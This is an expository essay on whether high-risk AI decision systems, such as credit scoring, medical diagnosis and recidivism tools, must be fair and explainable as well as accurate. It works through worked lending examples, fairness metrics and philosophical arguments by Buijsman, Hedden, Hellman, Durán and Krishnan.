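# Accuracy, fairness and explanation in high-risk AI decisions

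## The basic concepts of accuracy, discrimination and interpretability

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. Most of these systems use patterns in past cases to predict something about a person, and many do so in ways that even their makers cannot explain. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that an organisation may use such a system as long as it is accurate enough. Critics reply that a just decision must also be fair, and some of them add that nobody can ensure fairness without understanding how the system works. The example of an imagined lender is enough to introduce the few terms this dispute depends on.

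Suppose the lender has records showing the incomes, debts and late payments of several thousand past borrowers, and whether each one repaid. A computer program searches the records for patterns and produces a *model*, a rule that turns a new applicant's details into a risk score. The score estimates the chance that the applicant will default. The lender picks a threshold and turns down everyone who scores above it. To check the model, the lender tries it on 1,000 other past borrowers whose outcomes are known. Its predictions are correct for 900 of them.

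Whether 90% is good depends on what happens to the other 100 people. Banks also use models to detect stolen credit cards. These models often make mistakes, but in the United States a cardholder's liability for fraud is usually limited to 50 dollars, so the bank bears most of the cost. Someone wrongly refused a mortgage bears the harm alone and may never learn of the error. *High-risk* AI is AI whose mistakes can seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The term also has a legal meaning in Europe. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarises it. The law's *Annex III* lists the high-risk uses, including credit scoring, and these carry their own legal duties. The classification rule in *Article 6* takes effect for the listed uses on 2 December 2027.

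### Accuracy and the four counts

*Accuracy* is the share of a model's outputs that match the recorded answer, here 900 out of 1,000. Behind that one figure stand four counts. The lender's model looks for defaulters, so a "positive" is a person whom the model flags as a likely defaulter, which is bad news for the applicant. (In hiring, a positive is usually a job offer, and the switch is a common source of confusion.)

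| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 true positives | 50 false positives | 200 |
| Not flagged | 50 false negatives | 750 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four further quantities come straight from the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the predicted thing is true: 200 of 1,000 people defaulted, or 20%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives (here, everyone who repaid) whom the model wrongly flags: 50 of 800, or 6.25%.
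- The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives (here, everyone who defaulted) whom the model misses: 50 of 200, or 25%.
- *Precision*, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people whom the model rightly flags: 150 of 200, or 75%.

The false positive rate is usually defined as the number of false positives divided by the number of people who are in fact negative, as in lecture notes from the University of Toronto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* mistakenly divides by everyone the model flagged, which here would give 50 of 200, or 25%. That figure is one minus precision. The difference matters for fairness because the usual rate measures how likely the lender is to turn down a borrower who would repay.

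Accuracy alone is an incomplete measure of a model. Because 80% of applicants here repay, a model that approved everyone would be right 80% of the time but couldn't tell borrowers apart. Accuracy also gives equal weight to approving someone who defaults and refusing someone who would have repaid, although these mistakes cost a lender different amounts. Suppose a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. If we count the profit on a repaid loan as 1, an applicant with a chance $p$ of defaulting brings in $(1-p) - 6p$ on average, which is positive only if $p$ is below one in seven. A lender who wants to maximize profit should therefore refuse applicants whose risk is above about 14%, whereas one who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should refuse only those whose risk is above 50%.

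The lender wants to predict whether this person will repay this loan (the *target*), but the data often record a related outcome instead (a *proxy*). In credit-score data that the US Federal Reserve published, the recorded outcome was whether people had fallen at least 90 days behind on one or more accounts, or had acquired a new collection account or public-record item. A model can be 90% accurate at predicting that outcome but less accurate at predicting repayment. Outside a test like this one, the lender also never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

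Now suppose the 1,000 borrowers are 500 men and 500 women, 100 in each group defaulted, and the lender can choose between two models. Both models produce the four counts in the table above.

| | Good borrowers flagged | Defaulters missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, men | 25 | 25 | 90% |
| Model 1, women | 25 | 25 | 90% |
| Model 2, men | 5 | 45 | 90% |
| Model 2, women | 45 | 5 | 90% |

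Reporting accuracy separately for men and women does not reveal the difference, since it is 90% everywhere. But under Model 2, a woman who would repay is nine times as likely to be refused a loan as a man who would repay (11.25% against 1.25%), while nearly half of the men who would default get loans. In 2016 the news site ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that many American states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ProPublica reported a similar pattern: COMPAS made mistakes about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often. Lipton (2016) notes more generally in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that before handing control to a model, people may care "for which examples it is right" as well as how often.

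### Three measures of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests for fairness between groups, but most are variants of three. In the formulas below, $Y=1$ means that a person defaults and $Y=0$ that they repay; $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the loan is refused and $\hat{Y}=0$ that it is granted; $R$ is the risk score; and $A$ is the person's group, with $a$ and $b$ as any two groups. $P(\ldots \mid \ldots)$ is the share of people meeting the condition after the bar who also meet the condition before it.

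*Calibration within groups* requires a score to mean the same in every group, so that of the women who score 30% about 30% default, and likewise of the men:

$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = r$, for every score $r$ and every group $a$.

*Equal error rates*, which computer scientists often call equalized odds, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in each group:

$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$, for $y=0$ and for $y=1$.

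*Demographic parity* requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group:

$P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=0 \mid A=b)$.

Model 2 fails two of these tests. Its error rates differ between men and women, and it would give loans to 88% of the men and 72% of the women. The counts are not enough to tell whether it is calibrated, because that depends on the scores behind the decisions.

Each measure reflects a view of what a lender owes people. Under equal error rates, people who would repay have the same claim to a loan whichever group they belong to. Demographic parity gives each group an equal claim whatever its repayment record. A lender could therefore satisfy it by choosing male borrowers carefully and picking the same share of women at random. The women would then default more often, and their record would count against later female applicants. Calibration requires a score to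 be accurate evidence of risk for each group. If a score of 30% meant a real risk of 30% for men and 15% for women, the lender would be overstating women's risk. Even a calibrated score gives only the default rate among everyone who receives it, and does not show whether a particular person will default.

Measuring calibration and equal error rates also means treating the recorded outcomes as correct. If the records are biased against one group, a model can meet either standard and still reproduce that bias. All three measures can be satisfied together in special cases, but they generally conflict mathematically when base rates differ between groups.

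### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law is older than these formulas and is based on protected traits. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list race, ethnicity, religion, sex, national origin and age as traits that American law generally protects in lending, employment, housing and education. A lender *directly* discriminates if it treats someone worse because of such a trait, for example by adding five points to the risk score of every woman. It *indirectly* discriminates if it applies a neutral rule that burdens one group more without good justification. Refusing to lend to part-time workers could be indirect discrimination in a country where most part-time workers are women. American lawyers call the two kinds disparate treatment and disparate impact.

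Most of the argument in cases of indirect discrimination is about whether the practice is justified. The retailer Staples offered lower online prices in areas where a competitor had a shop nearby, and these areas were richer on average. Some people will see this as ordinary competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that those who find it unfair draw on the same intuitions as complaints of indirect discrimination.

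Deleting the column marked "sex" from the data does little to rule out direct discrimination if enough other columns remain. Many details of a person's life differ slightly between men and women on average, and although each is only weak evidence of a person's sex, a few hundred together can identify it with high accuracy. If sex helped to predict default before the deletion, training on the remaining details can produce nearly the same model. Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, in *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, call a variable that substitutes for a protected trait in this way a proxy. This is a second use of the word, since the proxy here stands in for the trait rather than the target.

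People also disagree about which kind of discrimination this would be. The Stanford entry reports an argument by Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who consider a program that has no data on sex and learns that people with mathematics degrees make good programmers. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if steering boys towards mathematics and girls away from it is part of what makes sex a social category, then the program is still using sex.

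### Opaque models, interpretable models and explanations after the fact

So far the lender has needed only the model's outputs and the borrowers' outcomes. With many modern models, looking inside would not help much. The philosopher Buijsman (2026) gives two reasons in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*. A deep neural network (a model made of many layers of simple arithmetic) performs too many operations for anyone to survey, and the individual operations do not stand for anything a person would recognise, such as "high debt". An engineer can print out every number and still be unable to explain why the network gave one output and not another. Such a model is *opaque*, which makes its mistakes hard to foresee. For example, Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

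An *interpretable model* is simple enough for people to follow how its inputs lead to its output. The lender might use a scorecard that adds a set number of points for each risk factor, such as a late payment or a high ratio of debt to income. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, has given interpretability as a reason for building its credit models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors.

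Interpretability comes in degrees, and Lipton separates several meanings of the term. It can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has a plain meaning, or that people understand the training method well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. A scorecard with ten lines has the first two properties, but one with ten thousand lines lacks the first, so a very long list of rules can be harder to follow than a small neural network. Even a weight that looks easy to understand can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

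If the lender prefers to keep its neural network, it can try a *post-hoc explanation*, in which a separate method explains an opaque model's output afterwards. One common method makes many slight changes to a single applicant's details, records how the network's score changes, and fits a simple model to the results. The applicant might then learn that the debt ratio counted most. That finding holds only for applicants with similar details, and the simple model is an approximation that may not be faithful to the network. Other methods train a second system to write explanations in ordinary language. Lipton warns that these explanations can be plausible without describing what the first system did, especially if designers tune them to satisfy readers. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, in *Justifiability and AI*, report the criticism that such methods merely rationalise after the fact.

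Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) do not accept this vocabulary. In *What is Interpretability?*, they argue that a neural network is explainable because the standard philosophical accounts of explanation apply to its outputs as to any other phenomenon. On their view, a more complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation, and interpretation means turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. This is a useful correction to loose talk of "unexplainable" AI, but it does not change much for the lender's customers. An applicant who is given a list of the ten million multiplications behind a decision has an explanation in their sense, but she still cannot tell why she was refused a loan.

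### Causes and justifying reasons

Even if the lender finds out exactly how an output arose, it has not shown that the output is right. In an example from the Stanford entry, a bank's records happen to include several borrowers named Jamila, all of whom defaulted, so the model learns to assign a higher risk score to anyone with that name. When a new Jamila applies and the bank refuses her, the full causal explanation is that her name raised her score, but this gives no reason to think she would fail to repay. If, unknown to the model, she lost her job last week and would indeed default, the refusal is correct, but the job loss that justifies it played no part in producing it.

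A causal account describes what led to an output, whereas a *justifying reason* is what makes the output right. An interpretable model provides causal accounts directly, and a post-hoc explanation provides one if it is faithful. Judging whether the factors in a causal account are good grounds for the decision requires knowledge of the world outside the model.

Lipton describes a real case in which a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave patients lower risk scores if they also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the scores to decide who could wait would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. The causal account helped doctors see what to question, but they needed medical knowledge to recognize that asthma was no reason for less care.

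*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes algorithmic fairness, which is concerned with equitable outcomes, and explainable AI, which is concerned with interpretable reasoning, as largely independent fields. The lender has to deal with both at once. Is 90% accuracy enough to justify using a model when nobody can say why it turns people down? If not, what does fairness add, given that two equally accurate models can treat men and women so differently? Can the lender find and remove discrimination by counting outcomes alone, or does someone have to understand how the model works?

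## The argument that just outcomes must be both accurate and fair

The argument for judging the lender's model by accuracy alone comes mainly from medicine, where doctors have long relied on drugs and judgements they could not explain. Others reply that a just decision must also be fair, but they disagree about what fairness adds. Some of them think that being accurate about the right target already covers most of it.

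### The case for accuracy alone

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that using opaque models is not very different from ordinary medical practice. As Buijsman recounts in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (2023), clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug helped. Theories about mechanisms have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but a series of clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

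London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation. Suppose that among 1,000 patients with cancer, an opaque model misses 50 and an interpretable one misses 80. A hospital that chose the interpretable model because it was easier to understand would leave 30 more people undiagnosed. Some authors have called this preference a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, reply that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters even to someone who cares only about results, because patients don't benefit from a model that their doctors ignore.

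Defenders of accuracy also point out that the pneumonia model, which gave asthmatic patients low risk scores, correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were already giving. It would have been wrong about who would die without that care, but nobody had trained it to predict that. Their remedy is to use a model only for the exact task on which it has passed its tests.

Buijsman objects that aspirin is a treatment, whereas a diagnostic model helps to make a decision. A doctor who cannot say how lithium works can still say that she prescribed it because it helped patients with similar symptoms and trials support its use. This is true, but a doctor who follows a well-tested model can cite its tests in much the same way. However, she can't check whether the model weighed this patient's symptoms sensibly. Buijsman leaves it open whether people trust doctors for their reasons or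 for their track record.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend opaque models by appealing to *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not the believer can give reasons for it. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. Durán and Jongsma imagine a model that calculates chemotherapy doses. If the model is reliable, they argue, medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right even though nobody can follow the calculation.

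Their version, *computational reliabilism*, requires more than a high test score. It uses four signs of reliability that Durán and a co-author first proposed for computer simulations. Developers should check the model against known solutions and experimental data, and find out whether its results depend on some artificial simplification. The successes and failures of similar systems and the judgement of experts in the field also count.

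Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, shows why a test score is not enough to show that a system is reliable. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups. Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, but strictly it is the chance that the network ranks a random member of the "criminal" group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained the network, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found a pattern rather than just memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that the network is reliable, because facial traits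 alone do not give anyone good grounds for believing that a person is a criminal.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency would give people enough reason to trust a model, because a post-hoc explanation comes from a second program that people also need a reason to trust. Buijsman replies that this regress stops quickly for some methods. One such tool finds the smallest change in an applicant's details that would reverse a decision. It can be right about that change without a third tool to confirm it, although it leaves most of the model unexplained. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point to an apparent inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but elsewhere they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a model is reliable.

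A model can also stop being reliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly learns to diagnose more serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, the model's diagnoses may still lead to unnecessary surgery for those patients. Aspirin does not change in this way. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, so a defender of accuracy would have to keep testing a model for as long as anyone used it.

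Durán and Jongsma accept that even a reliable model's output is not enough to determine what a doctor should do. In their example, a model predicts that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once for safety, while others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the prediction but disagree about which risk is worse. Véliz and colleagues add that a model which recommends treatments may already have such value judgments built in, for instance about how much pain a longer life is worth, and that doctor and patient cannot find this out if the model is opaque.

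### From right outcomes to just outcomes

Buijsman (2026) thinks that these arguments all implicitly rest on what the philosopher John Rawls called *imperfect procedural justice*. A criminal trial has a right result that does not depend on the trial itself, since the court should convict the defendant only if he is guilty. No procedure achieves this every time. On Rawls's account, a trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Defence lawyers and impartial judges help it do so. A particular verdict is justified because the court followed such a procedure, even if the verdict is mistaken.

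If a model replaces the trial, accuracy seems the natural measure of how often it reaches the right result. London's position is close to this. Durán and Jongsma's is further from it, since they claim only that doctors are justified in believing a reliable model and say that acting on it takes further deliberation.

Buijsman then turns the same idea against the view that accuracy is enough. He makes the point briefly and conditionally, but it is easier to examine as a series of steps:

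1. A procedure is justified only if it leads to the right outcomes often enough.
2. In high-stakes decisions about people, the right outcomes are the just ones.
3. Just outcomes are both accurate and fair.
4. A technically accurate model can produce unfair outcomes.
5. So technical accuracy may not be enough to justify using a model.

The first premise needs the word "only" because, if good outcomes were just one of several ways to justify a procedure, an unfair model might be justified in some other way. People who defend accuracy can hardly object to this premise, since they hold that outcomes are what count. Some of their opponents think good outcomes are not enough. Meyerson and Mackenzie, whom Buijsman quotes, argue that defendants should have a chance to speak for themselves even when the court could reach the right result without hearing them. Their argument adds a requirement to the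 premise but does not refute it.

The second premise is more plausible for some decisions than for others. Whether a tumour is malignant is a question of fact, and the right diagnosis is the true one, but who should get a kidney is not only a question of fact. *Hammer or Measuring Tape?* (Heinrichs, 2023) discusses an American transplant policy that sought the most years of healthy life from each organ. The policy favoured good tissue matches, which help a transplant to last. Because most donors were white, people of colour received fewer transplants, even though the policy took no account of race. A reformed policy gave less weight to tissue matching, trading some of the health benefit for more equal access. Officials could not have worked out which policy was right from even a perfect forecast of how long each kidney would last.

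Lending is more like the kidney case than the tumour case. A court can assume that guilty people deserve conviction, but it is less obvious that everyone who would repay deserves a loan, or that everyone who would default deserves a refusal. A lender can therefore count its correct predictions without having decided what the right outcomes are.

The third premise combines two kinds of complaint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joel Feinberg distinguished cases where what a person is due depends on her alone from cases where it depends on how others fare. A woman who would have repaid her loan can complain about a refusal without comparing herself to anyone. If the lender turns down such women far more often than such men, as it would under Model 2, they have an additional complaint that can't be seen in any single decision. "Accurate and fair" must therefore describe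 the whole pattern of decisions. The two requirements are also separate, since a lender who tossed a fair coin for every applicant would have equal error rates for men and women but make useless decisions.

The fourth premise seems to follow from the same example, since Model 2 was just as accurate as Model 1. But the example shows unfairness only if an uneven spread of errors is unfair, and not everyone agrees that it is.

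### Fairness as accuracy about the right target

Many unfair models predict the wrong thing. Suppose an employer wants reliable staff and trains a model on references from past managers. If those managers called women unreliable for absences they overlooked in men, the model could predict references accurately and still misjudge reliability. Training the model on a better measure of reliability would make it both fairer and more accurate. This case gives no reason to think that fairness and accuracy are separate goals.

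But real models make mistakes even when they predict the right target, so anyone who takes this view has to say which mistakes are compatible with fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, answers with a thought experiment. Each person gets a random coin and then goes to room A or room B at random. The coins have different biases, and each is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other algorithm could be expected to do as well.

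Now suppose room A has 12 people with coins marked 0.75 and 8 with coins marked 0.125, while room B has 10 people with coins marked 0.6 and 10 with coins marked 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their biases, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
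| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Precision | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms. Nine of the twelve people with 0.75 coins get heads, for example, and so do six of the ten people with 0.6 coins. But the algorithm makes twice as many mistakes in room B, where more of the coins are close to even. Hedden considers eleven statistical measures of fairness, and all except calibration fail here, although the base rates are equal. Since the algorithm is plainly fair, he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness.

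Hedden supports calibration by arguing that using uncalibrated scores seems to amount to treating people differently because of their group. He doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness. He also limits his claim to predictions, because people can use a fair prediction unfairly.

Calibration can also conflict with other ideas about fairness, such as a ban on using group membership. Hedden supposes that the coins have no labels, but that everyone in room A is known to have a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B a 30% chance. The only calibrated scores are then those based on the room. If the rooms were men and women, a lender in this position could keep its scores calibrated only by giving one sex worse scores because of their sex. Hedden is inclined to give up the ban rather than calibration.

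Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that a calibrated score does not mean the same thing for everyone. Suppose a model gives 100 women a 30% risk of default, and 30 of them default, as calibration requires. Among the self-employed, 25 of 50 default, but only 5 of the 50 employees do. The score is right for women as a group, but the real rate is 50% for the self-employed and 10% for the employees. Choosing which group should determine one person's probability is known as the *reference class problem*. Calibrating the score for every group would require a perfect model, because the people an imperfect model gets wrong are themselves a group.

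Hu argues that the other measures face the same problem, so her objection is not a reason to prefer them. A defender of calibration could reasonably reply that only certain groups matter morally, such as those defined by race or sex. But those groups matter largely because of how societies have treated them, and the groups in Hedden's rooms have no such history.

Critics have also questioned whether Hedden's coin example applies to people. In their reply to Hedden, Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints; Hertweck (2023) summarises the paper in *People are not coins*. One difference is that the label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of heads, whereas a borrower's score comes from the records of other people who resembled her in some respects. Hedden grants that his example is unrealistic but points out that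 one counterexample is enough to show that a measure is not necessary for fairness. This works against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but fairness could still require them between particular groups, for example when one group has long suffered discrimination. Whether fairness requires calibration may also depend on the case. *Is calibration a fairness requirement* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) describes one situation in which unequal calibration is unfair and another in which it is not.

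### Fairness in the distribution of errors

Other philosophers focus on how mistakes affect people. A false positive on a reoffending score takes away someone's freedom if a judge uses the score to decide who stays in prison, but it may help that person if the prison uses the score to decide who receives support services. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several authors who conclude that an algorithm's fairness depends partly on its likely use.

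The legal scholar Deborah Hellman gave an influential version of this argument in 2020. A court deciding whom to detain must weigh the harm of locking up a harmless person against the harm of releasing a dangerous one, and fairness requires it to weigh them the same way for Black and white defendants. If a tool makes many more false positives than false negatives for one group but not for the other, the people using it may be giving that group's freedom less weight.

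Hellman treats a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives as a sign of possible unfairness, but does not claim that it is unfair in itself, because the balance also depends on base rates. In Hedden's example of two rooms, the balance differs even though the base rates are equal. The algorithm uses the same threshold in both rooms, but makes three false positives for every false negative in room A and equal numbers of each in room B.

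Requiring equal error rates can also make predictions worse without helping anyone. Raising room A's false negative rate to room B's would require wrong predictions about three more people in room A and would benefit nobody in room B. The encyclopedia also reports Lazar and Stone's view, which avoids this difficulty. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably harming predictions for advantaged groups. No such improvement is possible in the coin example.

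Developers can often correct an uneven distribution of errors. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial recognition worked especially badly for dark-skinned women, and they traced the problem to training data with too few women and too few dark-skinned people. Developers could collect more photographs of both groups. Similarly, reliable borrowers in poor neighbourhoods have difficulty showing that they are good risks because they often lack the features that a model associates with repayment. A lender might be able to find them by collecting different information, such as records of rent payments. Whether an uneven distribution of errors is unfair therefore depends a good deal on what causes it and how hard it would be to correct.

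### Correct predictions in an unjust society

Suppose the lender measures repayment properly, has enough data on every group and makes few mistakes. It still lends less often to Black applicants than to white applicants, because Black applicants have lower incomes on average, partly because of past discrimination. Hellman argues that a lender that acts on its predictions in this case may *compound* the earlier injustice by carrying it into another part of people's lives. She thinks this gives the lender a moral reason not to act on them, though other reasons can outweigh it.

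Fahimi and colleagues adopt a classification by the mathematician Paola Lopez that helps separate this complaint from the others. *Technical bias* is a mismatch between data and reality that does not come from social inequality, as when a model uses records from before the Covid pandemic to predict people's job prospects after it. *Socio-technical bias* is a mismatch that does come from social inequality, as with the prejudiced references. *Societal bias* occurs when the data correctly describe an unjust reality.

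A model that is fully accurate about the right target has no technical or socio-technical bias, but it can have any amount of societal bias. This is the hardest case for the view that fairness is just accuracy about the right target. Fahimi and colleagues also conclude that developers can correct socio-technical bias within the system, and that discrimination law gives people a way to demand this. They argue that societal bias calls for redistribution or other political action, because changing a credit model will not undo unequal pay.

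Hedden would agree that the injustice in such a case may lie outside the algorithm. He compares it to a congestion charge, which may fall most heavily on poor drivers. He suggests that a government could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. A bank cannot change the tax system, but it could use another response Hedden mentions, which is to keep the scores as they are and set different risk thresholds for different groups. He and Hellman could therefore agree on what the bank should do while disagreeing about whether its algorithm is unfair. Such thresholds would raise other problems, since they treat people differently because of their group, and some of the additional borrowers would default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

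Accurate predictions of disadvantage can also be useful to the people they describe. Lopez, discussing an Austrian algorithm for job seekers, suggests that figures showing the poorer prospects of women and older people can help diagnose inequality. An agency can use those figures to give either more or less help to these groups.

Fahimi and colleagues admit that the line between socio-technical and societal bias is not always clear. Suppose that lenders used to charge women higher interest, and that more women defaulted as a result. The default records are correct, so they seem to reflect societal bias. But if the lender wants to know who would repay a loan on equal terms, the same records overstate women's risk, and the bias is socio-technical. The type of bias therefore depends on what the lender chooses to predict, and that choice settles part of the moral question.

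### Whether the goal must be legitimate

Accuracy and fairness together are not enough to make an outcome just. A government could predict which citizens will attend peaceful protests and arrest them in advance. Its predictions could be highly accurate and calibrated for every major group, with errors spread evenly, and the arrests would still be wrong for reasons unrelated to differences between groups. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* makes a similar distinction. It examines reasons to object to group differences, while an earlier chapter examines reasons individuals might object to how a scheme distributes resources or opportunities.

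Buijsman's argument can accommodate this case. If the right outcomes are the just ones, arresting a peaceful protester is never a right outcome, however well the police predicted the protest. The third premise should then be that just outcomes are *at least* accurate and fair, since the decision must also serve a legitimate goal.

Who has the authority to decide is harder to fit into an argument about outcomes. Buijsman reports the philosopher Seth Lazar's view that those who exercise power over others need proper authority and legitimate procedures, even if they use that power for the common good and achieve the best possible results. For example, a private citizen who imprisoned only guilty people and treated every group alike would still have no right to imprison anyone. Lazar argues that organisations which use AI to exercise power therefore owe explanations to the people subject to it.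 Other demands for explanation appeal to accuracy or fairness, but the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that an organisation can secure both without an explanation.

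## Three reasons for demanding explanations, and the replies to them

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that people who demand interpretable models usually have a further goal, such as checking that a model is trustworthy or does not discriminate. Understanding the model is one way to check, but there may be others, and people overlook them when they treat interpretability as the goal itself. Krishnan therefore recommends naming each goal and asking what would achieve it.

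Part of Krishnan's complaint is that nobody has said clearly what interpretability is. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, lists several things a person might want to understand, including the prediction itself, the workings that produced it, and the reasons that justify it. The last two can differ, as Jamila's loan showed. Krishnan compares getting an account of the workings to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons are firing. But she says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

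Her argument shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to make explanations compulsory. They have to name a goal and show that no other method achieves it as well at a reasonable cost. But going through a list of goals leaves open whether goals missing from the list require explanations. Having an explanation may also be the goal itself. If a woman simply wants to know why the lender turned her down, the lender cannot satisfy her any other way. And one explanation might serve several goals, whereas a lender that gives none may need a separate method for each.

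Buijsman sets out three problems that Krishnan discusses. The *justification problem* is whether decision-makers need an explanation to be justified in relying on an AI output. The *non-discrimination problem* is whether anyone needs explanations to find and prevent discrimination. The *reconciliation problem*, as Krishnan calls it, is how to combine an AI output with human judgement. It belongs to a broader *explanation problem*, which is whether the reasons behind a particular output matter in themselves, to the people who must weigh it or to the person it affects. The label "explanation problem" is not Krishnan's, and most of the arguments about affected people come from other philosophers.

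### The justification problem

One reason for demanding explanations is that a loan officer who receives a risk score seems to need to know where it came from before she can decide whether to believe it. Durán (2023), in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, describes this as the view that people are justified in believing an output because they know how the algorithm computed it. Krishnan replies with reliabilism, as Durán and Jongsma do for medicine. According to reliabilism, the officer is justified in believing the score as long as the model is usually right. Because reliabilism is a respected theory, Krishnan does not need to prove that it is true, and people who insist on explanations have to show what is wrong with it.

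*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the appeal of reliabilism with an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. An expert bird-watcher is justified in identifying a pink-spotted flycatcher even though she could not describe the mental process that produced her answer, while a novice who guesses correctly is not justified. A program that has learned from millions of bird photographs is in much the same position as the expert.

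Still, a good overall record may not show which individual outputs to trust. The lender's model was right about 900 of 1,000 people. Suppose it was right about 874 of the 950 with ordinary finances but only 26 of the 50 with unusual ones, such as recent immigrants. Its 90% accuracy then gives the officer little reason to rely on its prediction about a recent immigrant. Buijsman expects Krishnan to answer that separate software can detect unusual cases without explaining the model. But even if the software picked out all 50 people, it could not separate the 26 correct predictions from the 24 mistakes. An officer who learned that the model had treated a foreign address as a sign of debt could reject that prediction and still accept others. Buijsman grants that the officer would need to know enough about lending to judge the model's reasons, and that only experiments can show whether people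 catch more mistakes this way.

A reliabilist could reply that the relevant process is "using the model on recent immigrants", which is right only 52% of the time, so the officer is not justified. This is a fair reply, but it brings back the reference class problem. The more closely a group resembles one applicant, the fewer past cases there are for measuring the model's reliability. At some point there are too few to measure it, and the officer can examine only the model's grounds for this prediction.

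According to Buijsman, the philosopher Scott Robbins thinks that explanations are of little use even then. Robbins argues that an officer can use an explanation only if she already knows which considerations are acceptable, in which case she could write them down as rules and would not need machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision without being able to state rules for making it. Most of us can recognise a good driver, for instance, but could not write complete instructions for driving. Babic and colleagues add that people may agree on the considerations but not know how much weight each deserves. A law school might decide to look only at college grades and admission test scores, and use a model to find the best combination. But a simple formula with two factors would do this, so the example does not show that the school needs an opaque model.

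Smart and colleagues object to Krishnan's reply on different grounds, relying on a distinction that Durán and Jongsma accept between believing a prediction and acting on it. They agree that reliability can give people *epistemic justification*, which concerns belief, but deny that it gives *moral justification* for decisions with serious consequences. Moral justification, they argue, requires that the people affected can contest a decision and that someone is accountable for it. A prisoner whose sentence is longer because of an algorithmic risk score, for example, cannot present extenuating circumstances to the model.

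This is a good objection to treating reliability as sufficient, but it gives only limited support to interpretability. A ten-line scorecard cannot account for extenuating circumstances either. The prisoner needs a person with the time and authority to hear him and overrule the score. Smart and colleagues similarly recommend a "wrapper" of human procedures around the model, and they suggest that many calls for explainability are misplaced.

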